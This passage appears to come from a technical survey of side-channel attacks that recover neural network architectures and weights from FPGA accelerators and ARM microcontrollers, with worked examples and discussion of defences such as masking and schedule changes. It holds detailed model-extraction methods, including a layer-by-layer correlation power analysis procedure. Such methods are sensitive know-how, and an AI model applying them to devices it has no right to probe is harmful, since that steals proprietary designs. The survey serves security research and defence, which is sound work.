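
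An attacker can infer the number of filters in a layer from the way NVDLA divides its work. The small version computes up to eight filters at a time, so a layer with 20 filters runs in three batches, of 8, 8 and 4. The attacker sees the same pattern three times in the trace and knows that the layer has between 17 and 24 filters. Power use rises with the number of filters running at once, so the attacker can infer from the height of the third repetition that the last batch has four filters, for a total of 20.

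Fully connected layers run on the same circuits. A layer of 500 neurons produced 62 long peaks followed by a shorter one, which matches 62 groups of eight neurons and a final group of four (62 × 8 + 4 = 500). An attacker can thus recover the exact number of neurons on this accelerator without seeing any of them separately.

The remaining hyperparameters affect the number, width or height of the peaks. To infer them automatically, Gupta and colleagues built about 42 small networks that differed in these settings, recorded them running on the board, and used the recordings to train a classifier for each hyperparameter. They tested the classifiers on 100 traces from LeNet's first convolutional and pooling layers. In the table, "options" is the number of values each classifier chose between.

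| Hyperparameter | Effect on the trace | Options | Correct on LeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter size | Larger filters give wider peaks and a longer layer | 3 | 100% |
| Padding | More padding gives more peaks of the same width | 5 | 99% |
| Stride | A larger stride gives a shorter layer | 5 | 98% |
| Filters running at once | More filters give higher peaks | 3 | 100% |
| Pooling type (maximum or average) | No visible difference | 2 | 95% |
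| Pooling window | A larger window draws more power | 2 | 99% |
| Pooling stride | A larger stride draws less power | 2 | 99% |

These accuracies are high, but most of the choices were easy. For example, random guessing would get the pooling type right half the time. An eighth classifier had the harder task of identifying the filter size and the number of parallel filters together, out of 12 combinations, and it was right on 97% of the LeNet traces. The classifiers can also only output filter widths of 3, 5 or 7, so they would misread a layer with 1 × 1 filters, which many modern networks use.

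None of the eight classifiers determines the number or types of layers. Gupta and colleagues list both as recovered because the differences are visible in the traces, but they warn that counting the layers may take careful inspection, as the operations last only a few microseconds. The 2023 version tested only four classifiers, so it also relied on visible differences for stride and padding. The 2025 tests confirmed that stride and padding can be recovered automatically, at least in LeNet's first convolutional layer.

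Gupta and colleagues argue that the method applies directly to larger networks such as AlexNet and VGG, which consist of the same kinds of layers. They did not test this, and small error rates add up in a deep network. If errors were independent, the table's figures imply that an attacker would recover a convolutional layer fully correctly from one trace about 97% of the time (1.00 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 1.00), but 16 such layers only about 62% of the time. An attacker can repeat the measurement and take the most common answer, which removes random errors but not those that recur every time.

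Profiling every option in advance also becomes harder as the range of possible layers grows. Kurian and colleagues avoided this by building their reference recordings during the attack, one layer at a time. Their target was Google's Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator that is not an FPGA. Gupta and colleagues report that the method takes about three hours per layer and also works on networks whose layers do not run in a simple sequence.

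### Accelerators with a secret design

NVDLA's design is public, so an attacker can look up how many filters the accelerator computes at once and use that number to infer 20 filters from three batches. Other vendors encrypt their accelerators so that customers can load the circuit onto an FPGA without seeing how it works.

In *Side-Channel-Assisted Reverse-Engineering of Encrypted DNN Hardware Accelerator IP*, Gongye, Luo and colleagues (2024) attacked a commercial accelerator of this kind. They challenged the assumption that modern accelerators are too complex, and their signals too noisy, for physical attacks to succeed. According to a review by Horváth and colleagues, the attack used known inputs to recover the hardware design, the number and types of layers, the filter sizes, and 8-bit weights. No other FPGA attack in the review recovered as much.

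The hardware design matters to this result because recovering weights with CPA requires knowing how the circuit orders its calculations. When Yoshida and colleagues recovered weights from an FPGA in 2020, they had to assume that the attacker already knew the design. The weights were also harder to recover than in the attacks on binarized networks, because an 8-bit weight has 256 possible values instead of two.

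Mohammadi and colleagues mention a more recent attack, NNLeak, which extracts full models from AI accelerators by combining power analysis with several stages of correlation. *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (Lomet, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) seeks only the hardware configuration of accelerators generated with FINN, a framework that makes it easier to put neural networks on FPGAs. An attacker who knows this configuration, which is distinct from the network's architecture, can better interpret how long each layer takes.

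### Recovering inputs and weights when the architecture is known

The two FPGA papers that Tian and colleagues cite under architecture recovery used similar equipment, but in both the attacker already knows the architecture.

Wei and colleagues measured the power drawn by a Xilinx Spartan-6 FPGA as it ran the first layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. In a simulation, the convolution unit used over 80% of the power in this part of the accelerator. The filter moves one pixel per cycle, and the unit draws little power when the pixels it processes stay the same. An attacker who records only the power can therefore treat low-power cycles as background and recover the outline of the digit.

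Wei and colleagues tested the recovered images with a separate classifier that is 99.2% accurate on the originals. It identified the digit correctly in 81.6% of the images when the attacked network had 3 × 3 filters, but in only 64.6% with 5 × 5 filters, because larger filters make the outline thicker. They also considered an attacker who can run known images on the accelerator beforehand to build a table linking power use to pixel values. The highest recognition accuracy they report is 89%.

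Almost every step of this attack requires knowing the architecture. With a 3 × 3 filter, 12 pixels affect the power in one cycle: the nine under the filter and the three it has just left. The attacker needs the filter size to identify these pixels and the image width to place them correctly. Wei and colleagues also used the known number of clock cycles to calculate where the first layer ends in the trace. An attack that recovers the architecture must instead infer a layer's possible sizes from its measured length in the trace.

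Dubey and colleagues needed even more detailed knowledge of the network and the circuit, because they predicted the power use for each guess of the weights with a simulator that counts how many bits flip in the accelerator's whole tree of adders in every clock cycle. The tree adds up a neuron's inputs first in pairs and then in pairs of pairs. A value at the second level therefore depends on four weights, so they guessed four at a time. They suggest that an attacker who faces an unknown design could first use other techniques to locate the operations.

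The main purpose of their paper was to propose a defence called masking. The accelerator splits each pixel a into a random number r and the remainder a − r, processes the two separately, and adds the results at the end. For a weight w,

w × r + w × (a − r) = w × a

so the answer stays the same. The attacker doesn't know r and can no longer predict the values inside the circuit. The protected accelerator took 2.8 times as long to classify an image and needed 2.3 times the area.

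Masking does little to hide the architecture. Gupta and colleagues point out that it randomises values such as weights and inputs but leaves the number, types and order of the layers visible. They add that shuffling operations, another common defence for encryption hardware, doesn't help either, because the layers still have to run in the same order.

### Disguising layers by changing the schedule

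A defence that protects the architecture has to change the shape of the trace. In *NNReArch*, Luo, Duan and colleagues (2022) do this by changing the schedule, which is how the accelerator divides each layer into smaller steps. They worked with the Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA), which Tian and colleagues had attacked a year earlier. VTA can't process a large layer all at once, so the compiler that translates the network into instructions splits the layer into blocks. It normally picks a split that runs fast. Choosing a different split changes the trace without changing the network's output.

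To study the effect, Luo and colleagues held a probe near an FPGA board and averaged 50 recordings for each trace. A convolutional layer appeared as a burst of spikes followed by a quieter stall, repeated many times. Its duration is

duration = M × (N × w + S)

where M is the number of bursts, N the number of spikes in each burst, w the width of a spike and S the length of a stall. They traced these quantities to particular loops in the accelerator's code. In their set-up VTA handles 16 input channels at a time, so

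N = input channels / (16 × number of blocks the channels are split into)

A layer with 256 input channels produces 16 spikes in each burst if the compiler keeps the channels together, and eight if it splits them into two blocks. A layer with 128 channels kept together also produces eight, so an attacker who counts eight spikes has to consider both possibilities. The compiler's schedule also affects the number of bursts and the width of the spikes, so the attacker has to guess the schedule along with the layer's dimensions.

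The standard compiler makes the architecture easier to recover because it gives identical layers identical schedules. VGG-19, for example, has 16 convolutional layers but only nine different kinds. Once the attacker has worked out one layer of a given kind, the repeats take almost no effort. Luo and colleagues calculated that VGG-19 is therefore no harder to recover than the shallower VGG-16.

In balanced mode, one of its two modes, NNReArch gives identical layers different schedules while keeping them fast. For VGG-19, this increased the number of combinations of layer sizes and schedules that an attacker might have to check from 62,559 to 169,712, a factor of 2.71. The convolutional layers took 3.06% longer to run.

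In secure mode NNReArch also makes some layers imitate others. This works for pairs of layers that need the same number of multiplications. Luo and colleagues demonstrated it on a layer with 256 input channels, 256 filters of size 3 × 3 and an output 14 wide, and another with 128 channels, 128 such filters and an output 28 wide. The formula for multiplications gives

14² × 3² × 256 × 256 = 28² × 3² × 128 × 128 = 115,605,504

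With suitable schedules, the bursts of the two layers looked alike and only the stalls differed. Adding a pause of about 0.35 milliseconds to each stall of the first layer made the traces indistinguishable.

They then disguised eight of VGG-19's 16 convolutional layers in this way. One of them has 512 filters and an output 28 wide, but imitates a layer with 2,048 filters and an output 14 wide. An attacker who is deceived will use the wrong sizes to work out the next layer and make further mistakes. This mode made the convolutional layers 15.42% slower.

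Luo and colleagues measured the slowdowns but did not test the gains in security by trying to recover a protected network. The 2.71-fold increase in balanced mode is a weak defence, because a computer can easily compare a recording with 170,000 predicted traces. The count also depends on assumptions about the target, including that filters after the first layer are 1 or 3 wide.

Secure mode is more promising because it gives the attacker a plausible wrong answer, not just a longer list of candidates. Luo and colleagues expect it to enlarge the search massively but give no figure. An attacker who knows about the defence could also include disguised layers among the candidates. Three years later, Gupta and colleagues wrote that methods of this kind, including changes to the schedule, still had not been evaluated in detail against power traces from real hardware.

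## Counting layers and neurons on ARM processors from electromagnetic signals

The electromagnetic signal of an ARM microcontroller shows individual neurons, which are hard to tell apart in the trace of an FPGA accelerator. In *CSI NN*, Batina and colleagues used this signal to count the neurons and identify their activation functions. Later researchers extended the approach to convolutional networks and more powerful ARM processors.

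### The attacker and the equipment

The attacker in *CSI NN* is a competitor who legally buys a device and wants to know the design of its network. Batina and colleagues assume that the manufacturer has blocked copying the program from the chip, for example by disabling the debugging port, so the attacker measures the chip from outside while it works normally. The attacker can send it random inputs and see the outputs, but has no training data and does not know the architecture. The program that runs the network has no protection against side-channel attacks.

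Batina and colleagues developed their method on an Atmel ATmega328P, an 8-bit microcontroller from the AVR family, because it gives clean measurements. They mechanically opened the chip's package and held a near-field probe, an antenna that works at very close range, over the chip. An oscilloscope recorded one trace for each input, and they lined up the traces using signals that marked the start and end of each run.

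The researchers then targeted the ARM Cortex-M3, running at 84 MHz on an Arduino Due board. It is a harder target because it works on up to three instructions at once, each at a different stage, and its signal is noisier. They first ran an encryption program on the chip to find the best position for the probe. An attacker with a locked product could not load such a program, but could find the position using another chip of the same model.

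These conditions are more favourable than those an attacker would meet in a finished product. Batina and colleagues write that, with better antennas, the attack would also work through an unopened package, but they did not test this. A product may not provide start and end signals, and its chip may be doing other work at the same time. Maji and colleagues had to deal with such other activity in *Leaky Nets* (2021), where they attacked an ATmega328P, an ARM Cortex-M0+ and a custom RISC-V chip. They could see multiplications, additions and ReLU as distinct peaks in the power trace, but Méndez Real and Salvador point out that Maji and colleagues had to switch off peripherals such as the serial interface to get a readable signal. Maji and colleagues also assumed that the attacker already knew the architecture, since they wanted to recover weights and inputs.

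### Telling activation functions apart by their timing

The time that a microcontroller spends on an activation function depends on the arithmetic involved. ReLU only compares a number with zero. Sigmoid and tanh both need an exponential and a division:

sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

tanh(x) = 2 / (1 + e⁻²ˣ) − 1

Programs usually calculate exponentials and divisions in steps that depend on the input, so the running time also varies. Softmax takes longest because it needs an exponential for every neuron in the output layer.

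Batina and colleagues read these times, in nanoseconds, directly off the electromagnetic traces. They made 2,000 recordings of each function on the AVR chip, with random inputs between −2 and 2.

| Activation function | Shortest | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5,879 | 5,975 | 6,069 |
| Tanh | 51,909 | 184,864 | 210,663 |
| Sigmoid | 152,155 | 189,144 | 222,102 |
| Softmax | 724,366 | 813,712 | 877,194 |

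One measurement is enough to recognise ReLU or softmax, because their execution times don't overlap with those of any other function. Sigmoid and tanh are harder to tell apart, because their mean times differ by only about 2% and any time between 152,155 and 210,663 nanoseconds fits both. An attacker who times many inputs can still distinguish them, since only tanh ever takes less than 152,155 nanoseconds.

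The attacker can also plot the activation function's computation time against its input. The plot is more symmetric between positive and negative inputs for tanh than for sigmoid. To draw it, however, the attacker must know the sum that each neuron passed to its activation function, which depends on the weights. Batina and colleagues therefore recover a layer's weights before they determine its activation function.

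ReLU, sigmoid and tanh took different times on the ARM chip than on the AVR chip, but each still had a recognisable pattern. On the ARM chip, sigmoid and tanh had similar minimum times, and tanh had the higher mean and maximum. On the AVR chip, tanh had the lower mean and maximum, and a far lower minimum. An attacker therefore can't rely on the AVR table to identify functions on an ARM processor, and should first time them on the same model of chip. Batina and colleagues suggest such profiling to improve precision, especially when the product uses a common software library.

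The comparison works only if the network uses a function that the attacker has profiled. Horváth and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume ReLU, sigmoid, tanh or softmax, since these are by far the most popular, but they note that others exist, such as ELU. An attacker who had profiled only those four might mistake ELU for whichever was closest. ReLU is so common that guessing it for every hidden layer would often be right, so the activation function is usually a less valuable secret than the number and size of the layers.

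### Counting the neurons

In the trace, a neuron's multiplications form a run of similar peaks, and the activation function that follows has a clearly different shape. The attacker can count the neurons by counting how many times this pattern occurs.

Batina and colleagues first tried this on the AVR chip with a single hidden layer of six sigmoid neurons, and all six could be told apart in the signal. They then added layers to make a (6,5) network and a (6,5,5) network, where the numbers give the neurons in each hidden layer. On the Cortex-M3, they could see all 16 neurons of the (6,5,5) network by eye.

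They also tested a more realistic network on the Cortex-M3, with four hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons, ReLU in the hidden layers and softmax at the output. The network comes from side-channel research, where it helps recover encryption keys from recorded traces. One run takes 9.8 milliseconds, which gave about 4.6 million samples per trace at 500 million samples a second. This was too long to record easily at once at a useful resolution, so they recorded two neighbouring layers at a time. They averaged ten runs to reduce the noise.

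The size of each layer determines how many multiplications each neuron in the next layer performs. This network takes a set of 50 numbers as input and assigns the set to one of nine classes, which gives the following counts.

| Layer | Neurons | Multiplications per neuron | Multiplications in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Second hidden layer | 30 | 50 | 1,500 |
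| Third hidden layer | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| Fourth hidden layer | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Output layer | 9 | 50 | 450 |

The run therefore has 6,050 multiplications. At 84 MHz, 9.8 milliseconds is about 823,000 clock cycles. Each multiplication, including the work around it, takes roughly 136 cycles and spans 760 oscilloscope samples, which is long enough for single multiplications to be visible.

A close-up of the trace for one neuron shows 20 multiplication peaks followed by a ReLU peak, and Batina and colleagues report that this pattern appears 50 times in the full trace. They place the neuron in the third hidden layer, possibly because they counted from zero, but the layer with 50 neurons and 20 multiplications per neuron is the fourth. The counts of neurons and multiplications both match the network's true architecture.

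### Why the layer boundaries are hard to see

Counting all the neurons does not show how they divide into layers. The processor goes straight from one layer to the next, and the neurons on both sides of the boundary consist of multiplications and an activation function. Batina and colleagues saw minor features at the boundaries but could identify them only with low confidence. They chose multilayer perceptrons partly because layers of a single type are the hardest case for side-channel analysis.

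In the (6,5,5) network, a neuron in the second hidden layer performs six multiplications and a neuron in the third performs five, so the boundary between the layers may amount to one missing peak. Batina and colleagues also attacked a network with four hidden layers of 200 neurons each. Every neuron in its second, third and fourth hidden layers performs 200 multiplications, so there is no such difference between those layers.

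The layers were easier to tell apart in the larger network, where they differ in size. *SCA Strikes Back*, in which Batina, Bhasin and colleagues later summarized their work, repeats that the boundaries are unclear by eye in the small networks, but describes all four layers of the (50,30,20,50) network as clearly distinguishable. The number of multiplications per neuron can explain the boundaries after the second and third layers, where it drops from 50 to 30 and then to 20. Neurons in the first two layers all perform 50 multiplications, so something else must mark the boundary between those layers, perhaps a short pause while the program prepares the next layer.

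An attacker who could count every multiplication could also find that boundary by arithmetic. The trace would begin with 80 neurons of 50 multiplications each, followed by 20 neurons of 30 multiplications each. Because a neuron with 30 multiplications must follow a layer of 30 neurons, the last 30 of the first 80 neurons form one layer and the 50 before them form another. This requires a trace clean enough to count every peak. Batina and colleagues instead used a statistical test based on the recovered weights, which works even when neighbouring layers look identical.

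In their published traces, Batina and colleagues counted all the neurons in a network with three hidden layers and were unsure only about the boundaries between layers. This contradicts Méndez Real and Salvador, who write that neurons cannot be counted this way in deeper networks. Méndez Real and Salvador's claim that the attack still needs testing on larger and deeper networks is better supported. Batina and colleagues expect the effort to grow in proportion to the network's size, but their largest perceptron had 800 hidden neurons. They also knew the correct counts in advance and give no error rate, so it remains unclear how often an attacker would get the counts wrong for an unknown network.

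### Convolutional networks

Batina and colleagues also attacked a convolutional network on the Cortex-M3. It uses CMSIS-NN, ARM's library of neural network functions for its microcontrollers. ARM's *New neural network kernels boost efficiency in microcontrollers by 5x* describes a test of the library on a network with the same kinds of layers. The network sorts colour images 32 pixels wide into ten classes, using three convolutional layers, three pooling layers and one fully connected layer.

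The test provides only limited evidence about recovering a convolutional architecture. Batina and colleagues explain how to distinguish the two common types of pooling, which is possible because maximum pooling compares each number with the largest so far, while average pooling adds the numbers and divides. But they do not explain how to read the filter size, the stride or the number of filters from the trace, and most of the test concerns weights. In their review, Horváth and colleagues list *CSI NN* as an attack on multilayer perceptrons only.

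In *Like an Open Book?*, Joud, Moellic and colleagues (2023) studied more directly how much of the architecture an attacker could learn just by examining an electromagnetic trace. Their target was a Cortex-M7, a more powerful 32-bit microcontroller than the Cortex-M3. They studied the CMSIS-NN code to learn how it carries out each layer. Each layer repeats blocks of computation, which leave repeated patterns in the trace. The attacker matches these patterns to the code and uses common design practice to help interpret them.

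Joud and colleagues present this as the first such method for both multilayer perceptrons and convolutional networks on a high-end 32-bit microcontroller. They report a few difficult cases but consider the attack relatively simple, unlike weight recovery, whose difficulties on the same type of chip they had described a year earlier in *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters*. According to Horváth and colleagues, the attack recovers the number and types of the layers and then derives other hyperparameters from common configurations. The attacker does not need to know the network's inputs, which makes the attack less demanding than *CSI NN*.

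Even a fast microcontroller runs a convolutional network slowly enough for its layers to appear in an electromagnetic trace. ARM measured about 99 milliseconds per image on a Cortex-M7 at 216 MHz, or roughly 21 million clock cycles.

The attack depends on knowing the software. CMSIS-NN is public, so anyone can study its loops and run practice networks with it. If a manufacturer wrote its own functions, the attacker would not have this code to study, but the layers would still consist of repeated operations.

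### Recognising a whole network by its power use

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Open DNN Box by Power Side-Channel Attack*, tried to identify which well-known network a device runs, without looking for its individual layers. Their target was a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer. They say it has an ARM Cortex processor but don't say which one.

They reasoned that different architectures perform different numbers of operations and should therefore use power differently. In their model, a convolutional layer's power use is

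power = (pₘ + pₐ) × number of multiplications

where pₘ is the average power use of a multiplication and pₐ that of an addition, since each multiplication comes with one addition. Pooling and fully connected layers have similar formulas. The formula gives a total for the layer, however, whereas Xiang and colleagues classified networks by their average power over time and how much it varied. The model therefore explains only loosely why their method works.

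They measured the computer's voltage and current 400 times a second, less than a millionth of the sampling rate in *CSI NN*. At this rate, each image appears as a single peak. They multiplied voltage by current to get the power and grouped the measurements into batches of five images. For each batch, they calculated the mean, median and standard deviation. They trained a classifier on 80% of the batches and tested it on the rest.

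The classifier chose between six image-recognition networks: AlexNet, InceptionV3, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, MobileNetV1 and MobileNetV2. It was right 96.50% of the time on average, compared with about 17% for random guessing. Three simple statistics from a cheap, slow measurement can thus identify a standard network if it is on the attacker's list.

Companies often adapt a standard network by changing its last layers, so Xiang and colleagues repeated the test with three altered versions of each network. In one version of AlexNet, for example, they shrank the last three layers from 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 neurons to 2,048, 2,048 and 500. For the two ResNets they also rearranged the internal blocks. Accuracy fell only slightly, to 95.17%. However, they mixed traces from the altered networks into the data before dividing it for training and testing, so the classifier was probably trained on examples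 of every alteration. The result doesn't show that it would recognise a network altered in a way not included in its training data.

In this test the classifier gives only the original network's name. An attacker would learn that a product uses some version of ResNet-50, but not what its designers changed. This would be enough for someone who wants to download a public substitute, but not for a competitor interested in the modifications.

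Xiang and colleagues also varied the share of weights set to zero, since manufacturers often prune networks to save computation. The classifier still identified the architecture more than 95% of the time, but it got both the architecture and the level of pruning right only 75.88% of the time. They claim to be the first to use side channels to identify architectures in embedded devices, although they cite the 2018 version of Batina and colleagues' work, which had already recovered layers and neurons from a microcontroller.

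### Constant-time activation functions

As a defence, Batina and colleagues suggest making activation functions run in constant time, so that they take equally long for every input. Cryptographers have long studied how to calculate exponentials this way for public-key encryption. Constant-time functions would remove the timing pattern that helps an attacker distinguish sigmoid from tanh, but they would run somewhat slower.

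To hide which activation function a network uses, a designer would have to make all the functions take the same time. If the designer only extended each function on the AVR chip to its own longest measured time, sigmoid would always take 222,102 nanoseconds and tanh 210,663, and an attacker could tell them apart from a single measurement. Extending ReLU to match sigmoid would make it about 37 times slower, which defeats much of the purpose of using such a simple function.

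An attacker may be able to identify an activation function even when all the functions take the same time, because different operations produce signals of different shapes. In their 2026 survey, Mohammadi and colleagues describe ReLU as a sharp spike in the trace and softmax as a smooth curve. In *Simple Electromagnetic Analysis Against Activation Functions of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Takatoi, Sugawara and colleagues used such differences to identify the activation functions of a multilayer perceptron from only one or a few traces, regardless of the inputs. Horváth and colleagues report that this attack separated sigmoid from tanh, which are difficult to distinguish by timing.

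Takatoi and colleagues also repeated the timing attack from *CSI NN* and analysed how its results depend on the way a program implements each function. They conclude that reading the shape of the signal could defeat constant-time defences. They tested an Arduino Uno, a board with an 8-bit AVR microcontroller, because it gives high-quality measurements. The result suggests that constant-time functions in general may be vulnerable, but it doesn't show that the attack works on the noisier signals of an ARM chip.

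Constant-time functions also leave the number of neurons visible. Each neuron still involves multiplications followed by an activation function, and if every activation takes equally long, the pattern becomes more regular and the neurons may be easier to count. Shuffling and masking, the other defences that Batina and colleagues propose, leave the architecture visible on ARM processors, as they do on FPGAs.

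*Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) confirms this for shuffling by comparing power traces of a network's first hidden layer with and without shuffled multiplications. With shuffling, an observer could no longer tell which multiplication belonged to which input, but could still count the neurons in each layer by eye. This was expected, because the defence is designed to protect only the weights.

*MACPruning* (2025) presents a defence that skips some of a network's operations as it runs and is meant to stop attackers from recovering weights. It was tested on an ARM Cortex-M4 at 168 MHz. *Double Strike* (2026) describes ways around the defence, including one that works on a version whose code has no revealing branches. To hide the number of neurons, a program would have to add dummy neurons or disguise real ones, which takes extra time and memory. Joud and colleagues call for practical protections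 that fit microcontrollers' strict limits on both.

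## Using weight recovery to find layer boundaries

In *CSI NN*, Batina and colleagues used correlation power analysis (CPA) to locate the layer boundaries, which were hard to see in the trace. The method works because a neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the network's inputs, which the attacker knows, while a neuron in the second multiplies the first layer's outputs, which the attacker can calculate only with the first layer's weights. The attacker therefore has to recover weights even if the architecture is the only goal.

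### Recovering a single weight

CPA tests every possible value of a secret, and weights are harder to enumerate than the parts of an encryption key, because they are real numbers. Most programs store them in a 32-bit floating-point format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits:

value = (−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127)

This format allows about 4.3 billion bit patterns. Batina and colleagues assumed that every weight lies between −5 and 5 and searched to a precision of only two decimal places, which leaves about 1,000 candidates. They tested the attack with 1,000 traces per weight on the AVR chip, and report that the Cortex-M3 needed about twice as many measurements.

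The attack sometimes picks a neighbouring value, as when it returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89. A slightly wrong encryption key is useless, but a network with slightly wrong weights usually still works, so Batina and colleagues argue that weights can be easier to attack than keys.

Exact recovery is also possible, at least for one weight. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of a weight on an ARM Cortex-M4, with a 99% success rate from 171 traces. They had first recorded 50,000 traces of networks with known weights on the same board, and they assumed the attacker knows the architecture. They chose the first weight of the first layer because the attacker controls the number it multiplies. In later layers, the attacker generally doesn't know that number until they have recovered the earlier weights.

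### Testing two positions for one neuron

Suppose a network has two inputs, and the trace shows three neurons in a row with two multiplications each. The attacker has recovered the first two neurons. The third could belong to the same layer and multiply the network's inputs, or it could start the next layer and multiply the outputs of the first two.

The first neuron has weights 1 and 2 and uses ReLU, so inputs of 1 and 3 give an output of 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. The attacker runs the network five times and measures the power during the third neuron's first multiplication. For simplicity, the weight in that multiplication can only be 3 or 5. The last four columns give the Hamming weight of the product for each combination of position and weight.

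| First input | Second input | Output of first neuron | Measured power | Same layer, weight 3 | Same layer, weight 5 | Next layer, weight 3 | Next layer, weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 14.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 17.9 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 13.9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 16.2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | 14.0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Correlation with power | | | | −0.38 | 0.65 | 0.997 | −0.28 |

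The best correlation is 0.65 assuming the neuron is in the first layer and 0.997 assuming it is in the second, so a boundary lies just before it. The first input is 1 in both the first and fourth runs, so a neuron in the first layer would have calculated the same product and drawn about the same power each time. The measured power differs because this neuron takes the first neuron's output as its input, and that output rose from 3 to 7.

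Batina and colleagues do this for each of the neuron's possible inputs, note the highest absolute correlation under each hypothesis, and keep the hypothesis with the higher value. The test also yields the neuron's weights, since the guess with the highest absolute correlation in each column is the likely weight.

### Working through the network layer by layer

The full attack combines this test with the other measurements:

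1. Send in known random inputs and recover the weights of the first hidden layer, one neuron at a time.
2. Test each new neuron under both hypotheses. The layer is complete when a neuron fits the next layer better.
3. Calculate the sum that each neuron passes to its activation function, and identify the function from how its running time varies with that sum.
4. Calculate the layer's outputs, which are the inputs to the next layer.
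5. Repeat until the output layer, whose neurons correspond to the classes.

The steps overlap because the second hypothesis in step 2 requires the outputs of earlier neurons, which depend on the activation function. The attacker would therefore have to identify this function from the neurons recovered so far, before knowing where the layer ends.

An attacker can use one set of traces for every layer. Batina and colleagues stress that if a run is too long to record at once, each recording must cover two consecutive layers. A recording of only one layer would contain no boundary.

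They conclude that the attack scales linearly with the size of the network, which must mean the number of weights, since each weight needs its own analysis. Their network with four hidden layers of 200 neurons has about five times as many neurons as the (50,30,20,50) network, but 46 times as many weights (278,800 against 6,050). Horváth and colleagues also calculate that the work grows in proportion to the number of weights, and add that it becomes demanding for networks with millions of them.

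### How well the recovered networks performed

Batina and colleagues rebuilt three networks from measurements on the Cortex-M3 and compared their accuracy with that of the originals.

| Network | Task | Original accuracy | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron with hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 | Sorting side-channel recordings into nine classes | 60.9% | 60.87% |
| Perceptron with four hidden layers of 200 | Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.16% | 98.15% |
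| Convolutional network with seven layers | Sorting small colour images into ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 78.47% | 78.11% |

The convolutional network stored its numbers in an 8-bit fixed-point format, and the number of traces needed to identify a weight depended on how the program stored each product. When the program kept the product in a larger temporary variable, the correct weight stood out only after about 50,000 traces, with a correlation of about 0.1. When it first converted the product to 8 bits, 10,000 traces were enough and the correlation was about 0.34.

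These accuracies are indirect evidence that the boundaries were right. A misplaced boundary would give the attacker the wrong inputs for every later neuron, and the rebuilt network would be unlikely to match the original so closely. But Batina and colleagues do not report how often the boundary test chose correctly or how large the gap between the two correlations was, so the test's reliability is unclear.

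### Why deeper layers are harder to recover

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, including Batina, 2026) shows how quickly weight recovery becomes harder with depth. The paper simulates CPA on trained image classifiers. The attacker knows the architecture and, in the main experiments, receives the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance at every step of every sum, without noise. With such measurements, fewer than ten traces are enough to recover an AES encryption key.

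| Network | Layers with weights | Weights | Traces for a copy as accurate as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 8 | about 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million | more than 200,000 |

These figures are based on the Hamming distance. With the Hamming weight, the model that Batina and colleagues used for microcontrollers, the smallest network needed 20,000 traces. The figures are also for recovering a working approximation of each network, and even 150,000 perfect traces did not reveal every weight of the smallest one exactly.

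One cause is that the data vary less in deeper layers. A classifier reduces thousands of different images to a few classes, so the values it computes for different images become more alike with each layer, and ReLU turns many of them into zeros. CPA needs values that vary from run to run. If the first neuron in the example above had produced 3 in every run, each next-layer prediction would have been the same in all five rows, and no weight could have stood out.

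The choice of inputs affects how quickly the variation disappears. Qaiss and colleagues compared random-pixel images with real photographs. The random images led to more errors in nearly every layer, especially the deep ones. Batina and colleagues count it as an advantage that their attack needs only random inputs and no training data, but that advantage is smaller for deep networks, where the attacker would do better with images like those the network was built for.

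The other cause is rounding in floating-point arithmetic. Qaiss and colleagues studied networks that use a 16-bit format, in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Between 8 and 16, the gap is 0.0078125. Suppose a neuron's running sum is 8 and the next input is 0.5. A weight of 0.004 adds 0.002 and a weight of 0.006 adds 0.003. Both amounts are less than half the gap, so the processor rounds both sums back to 8. The two weights produce identical signals, which is called a collision.

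Collisions become more common as the sum grows. For the first weight in a filter, the true value and its nearest neighbour collided for about 25% of inputs. The rate was about 50% for the second weight and approached 100% for weights late in a long sum. The attacker then has to collect many traces to find the few in which the candidates differ.

Rounding also helps the attacker by erasing small mistakes. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the sums were identical again within a few steps. ReLU removes other errors because it turns both the right and the wrong value into zero when both are negative. A copy with many slightly wrong weights can therefore be as accurate as the original.

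That finding weakens a 2024 warning by Horváth and colleagues that errors in one layer would accumulate in the next. They simulated this by adding random noise to the weights of finished networks. To stay above 77.8% accuracy, MobileNet, a compact image classifier, needed a correlation above 0.9994 between true and recovered weights, which was higher than any published attack could achieve. The errors in an actual attack do less damage than random noise as long as the measurements are good, but noisy measurements cause larger errors that rounding no longer removes.

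Qaiss and colleagues also tested the attack with random noise added. Noise with a standard deviation of 4 bits raised the number of traces needed for the small network from 5,000 to about 200,000. At 8 bits it needed about 400,000, and at 16 bits 800,000 were not enough. They then matched the noise to that of an earlier attack on a graphics processor, which gave a standard deviation of 850 bits. With 12.24 million traces, the attack recovered only 33.9% of the weights in the first layer of EfficientNet-B0, another image classifier, and 1.74% of those in the second.

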